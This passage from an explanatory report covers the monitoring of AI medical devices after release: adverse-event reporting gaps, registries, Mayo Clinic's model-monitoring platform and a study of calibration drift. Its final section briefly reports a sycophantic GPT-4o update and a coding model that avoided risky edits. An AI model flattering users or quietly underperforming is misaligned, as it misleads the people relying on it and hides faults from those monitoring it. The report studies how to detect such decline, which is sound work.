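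*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports for only 36 of 691 devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of those 826, so a lack of reports or notices is weak evidence that a device is safe.

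Recalls were much more common among devices that appeared in both sources (8 of 16) than among those in neither (22 of 826). But this doesn't show that the reports gave early warning, because the study doesn't separate reports that came before a recall from those that came after. Manufacturers often issue a safety notice to announce a correction they have already decided on.

Data quality is a problem for all kinds of devices. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study in which more than a million MAUDE reports from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates.

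Summary reports, in which a manufacturer can describe several events at once, are even less informative. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that 38% of the summary reports in a recent study listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly listed only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. This matters for AI too, because 552 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for some form of summary reporting.

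### Looking for problems without waiting for complaints

Active surveillance means collecting data on a planned schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. One method is a registry, a database of every patient who receives a particular device or treatment and what happens to them. Unlike MAUDE, a registry includes the total number of uses. If it shows 500 missed findings in 50,000 scans with the old version and 280 in 20,000 with the new one, the miss rate per scan has risen from 1% to 1.4%. This comparison works only if the registry records the version and someone later finds out which scans the model got wrong.

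Hospitals can detect a decline sooner by pooling their data. A hospital that reviews 20 cases a week would need about 19 weeks to complete the earlier audit of 385 cases, while ten such hospitals together would need about two. However, pooling can hide a problem at a single hospital. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% at one of the ten, the average rises only to 11%, so the network also has to examine each hospital separately.

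Later reports and diagnoses can show whether a model was right. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing an AI system's findings with the report that the radiologist writes anyway. Software would extract the findings from the report, along with links to the relevant parts of the image, and send them to a central database. A decline in the system's performance at one hospital could then trigger a warning to the others. The proposal comes from Philips, which makes radiology software, and includes no results.

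Its main weakness is that the radiologist sees the AI's findings before writing the report. If the radiologist accepts an aneurysm that the AI wrongly marked, as inexperienced readers often did in the study described earlier, the monitor will count the error as correct. A later biopsy or operation is a better check, but only some patients have one, and the AI's findings may influence who does.

Scheduled reviews help detect slow decline because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend them for radiology AI, along with having experts check a share of outputs. They also propose monitoring all of a hospital's AI products through the shared platform that runs them, because a separate monitoring system for each of the nearly 700 products then on the market would cost too much. A shared platform can easily check whether every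 product is receiving the right kind of scan, but checking accuracy still requires a set of correct answers for each product.

The FDA's MedSun programme falls between active and passive surveillance. It began in 2002 and now takes reports from over 300 clinical facilities, according to the FDA (2026). The facilities work with the agency to detect and understand device problems, and MedSun shares safety information in a monthly newsletter. This standing relationship should make it easier for the FDA to get details missing from a report. But MedSun depends on staff noticing that something is wrong, so it has the same difficulty detecting a gradual decline.

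### A monitoring platform at the Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson et al., JMIR Medical Informatics, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of a hospital monitoring its own model. It describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which patients in two of the clinic's hospitals need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

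The team spent six months building the platform, which shows:

- the distribution of the model's scores over the past two weeks, compared with the scores on its training data;
- the same comparison for every input, with a ranking of how much each one matters to the model;
- the share of missing values for each input since release;
- the number of predictions made each day, since a sudden drop to zero would suggest a broken data feed.

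Four people take turns monitoring the model, a month at a time. They check it on Mondays, to find anything that broke over the weekend, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong, or about 9 to 17 hours a year, excluding repairs. The article doesn't give a cost in money.

When the team finds a problem, it sends clinicians a colour-coded message. Yellow means performance may have suffered, for example because the scores are a day old, and clinicians should use their discretion. Red means they shouldn't use the tool until someone has fixed it.

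Most of the faults were in the software around the model. The article lists 14 problems between August 2019 and May 2023, including server restarts, an expired certificate and errors after an upgrade to the hospital's record system. In the most instructive case, the number of results reaching the model from troponin tests, which check blood for signs of heart damage, gradually fell because the laboratory had started using a new code that the model didn't recognise. The team fixed this by adding the new code, without retraining the model.

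Continuous learning might have made that problem worse. Faust and colleagues considered it but worried that a model could treat missing results as meaningful when they were missing because a code had changed. The model would then have learned a pattern that became wrong once someone repaired the data feed.

The platform doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, which is a major gap. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but dropped the plan as other work piled up. Even those data would have been hard to interpret, because the model is meant to influence who receives palliative care.

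This gap makes one of the findings ambiguous. Over two years, the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the total rise was about 3.7 points, which could be a large change for a model that gives most patients a score near zero. Patients may have been sicker, or the model may have begun to overestimate their needs, but without outcomes there is no way to tell which from the platform.

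A single blind audit of 385 charts would take several times as long as a year of Mayo's routine checks. The routine checks are worth doing because they find broken data feeds within days, but they can't replace the audit.

### Four models followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides rare evidence of how models' performance changes in live use without retraining. The study followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Two predicted emergencies from hospital records, one helped outpatient doctors make a diagnosis, and one used scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The models and their thresholds stayed the same throughout.

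The table gives each measure before release, in the first six months of use and after that. For calibration, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Delay before outcomes are known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 1–3 days |
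| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 3–14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 2–8 weeks |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 7–30 days |

All four systems got worse. The ward model's probabilities had become misleading, even though its AUC of 0.78 might still seem acceptable. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted curve, the model overestimated the risk for the sickest patients, with a predicted 80% corresponding to a true risk of about 65%, and underestimated it for those who seemed safe, with a predicted 5% corresponding to about 8%.

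Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails before AUC does. The clearest examples are the ward and sepsis models, whose calibration had slipped after six months while their AUC had barely changed. The scan model fits this conclusion less well, since its AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period. The Perth simulation of hospital admissions had the same pattern as the ward and sepsis models.

Kopanitsa also looked for early warning signs that don't require outcome data. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in patients' age or other characteristics were. In the ward and sepsis models, the growing gaps were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis leaving out one system at a time, measures of the data feed explained another 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration,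 compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

A hospital can see missing inputs immediately but may wait weeks for a diagnosis, which is a strong practical reason to monitor missing inputs. Mayo's troponin problem is a good example. But the study doesn't establish that missing data caused the decline. It also doesn't report how often missing data increased without a decline, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

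Successful treatment could explain some of the apparent decline, as in the septic shock example, because the two systems whose calibration worsened most were the ones that flagged patients to staff for urgent attention. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but didn't model it. The outcome rates varied little, from 8.7% to 9.1% for the ward model and from 6.4% to 7.0% for the sepsis model, which is some evidence against a large effect.

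The study covered four anonymous systems at one organisation and excluded systems that developers frequently retrained. It therefore can't show how fast models decline elsewhere or whether retraining would have helped. Its strongest result is that a model can decline substantially within two years of passing its tests, even if nobody changes it.

### How much monitoring vendors disclose

It is hard to tell from public documents how many vendors look for this kind of decline. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that manufacturers of 71.8% of the devices it examined had reported no results from a safety assessment, let alone from monitoring after release. The public summaries of change plans for radiology devices don't describe continuous monitoring either. Some of these companies may monitor their products privately, but a hospital can't assume they do.

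Hospitals that want to check models themselves need staff who understand both the model and the data. Mayo had a data science team and still couldn't find time to collect outcomes. When the clinic furloughed IT staff during the pandemic, repairs that normally took a day took up to a week. A small hospital with dozens of purchased models would struggle to do even Mayo's basic checks on each, which makes shared platforms and pooled monitoring more attractive.

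### Chatbots and coding assistants

A company that runs a chatbot can record the two pieces of information that MAUDE lacks: which version wrote each reply and how many replies there were. It also has far more data than a hospital. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of replies that wrongly agree with the user takes about 5,700 graded replies. That is a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's replies, whereas a hospital ward could take years to see that many cases.

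Developers usually don't know what happens after a conversation with their model ends. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the user may see a doctor, get better anyway or never come back, and the log looks much the same in each case. Developers therefore rely on complaints and usage data, which reveal some faults much better than others. Cursor saw the rate of edits fall and noticed that its coding model was avoiding risky ones. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, partly because of user feedback, but that update changed the model suddenly. If the same flattery had built up over a year, users would have had no recent, less flattering version to compare it with, and many might have come to expect it.

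Outside testers can help detect degradation because they don't depend on the company's choice of metrics. A tester who asks the same questions every month can compare today's answers with those from a year ago, and can look for faults that users enjoy or never notice. But testers don't know how often real users ask such questions, and a company may change the model between tests without telling them. A fixed set of public questions can also end up in the training data, and scores may then rise while answers to other questions get worse.
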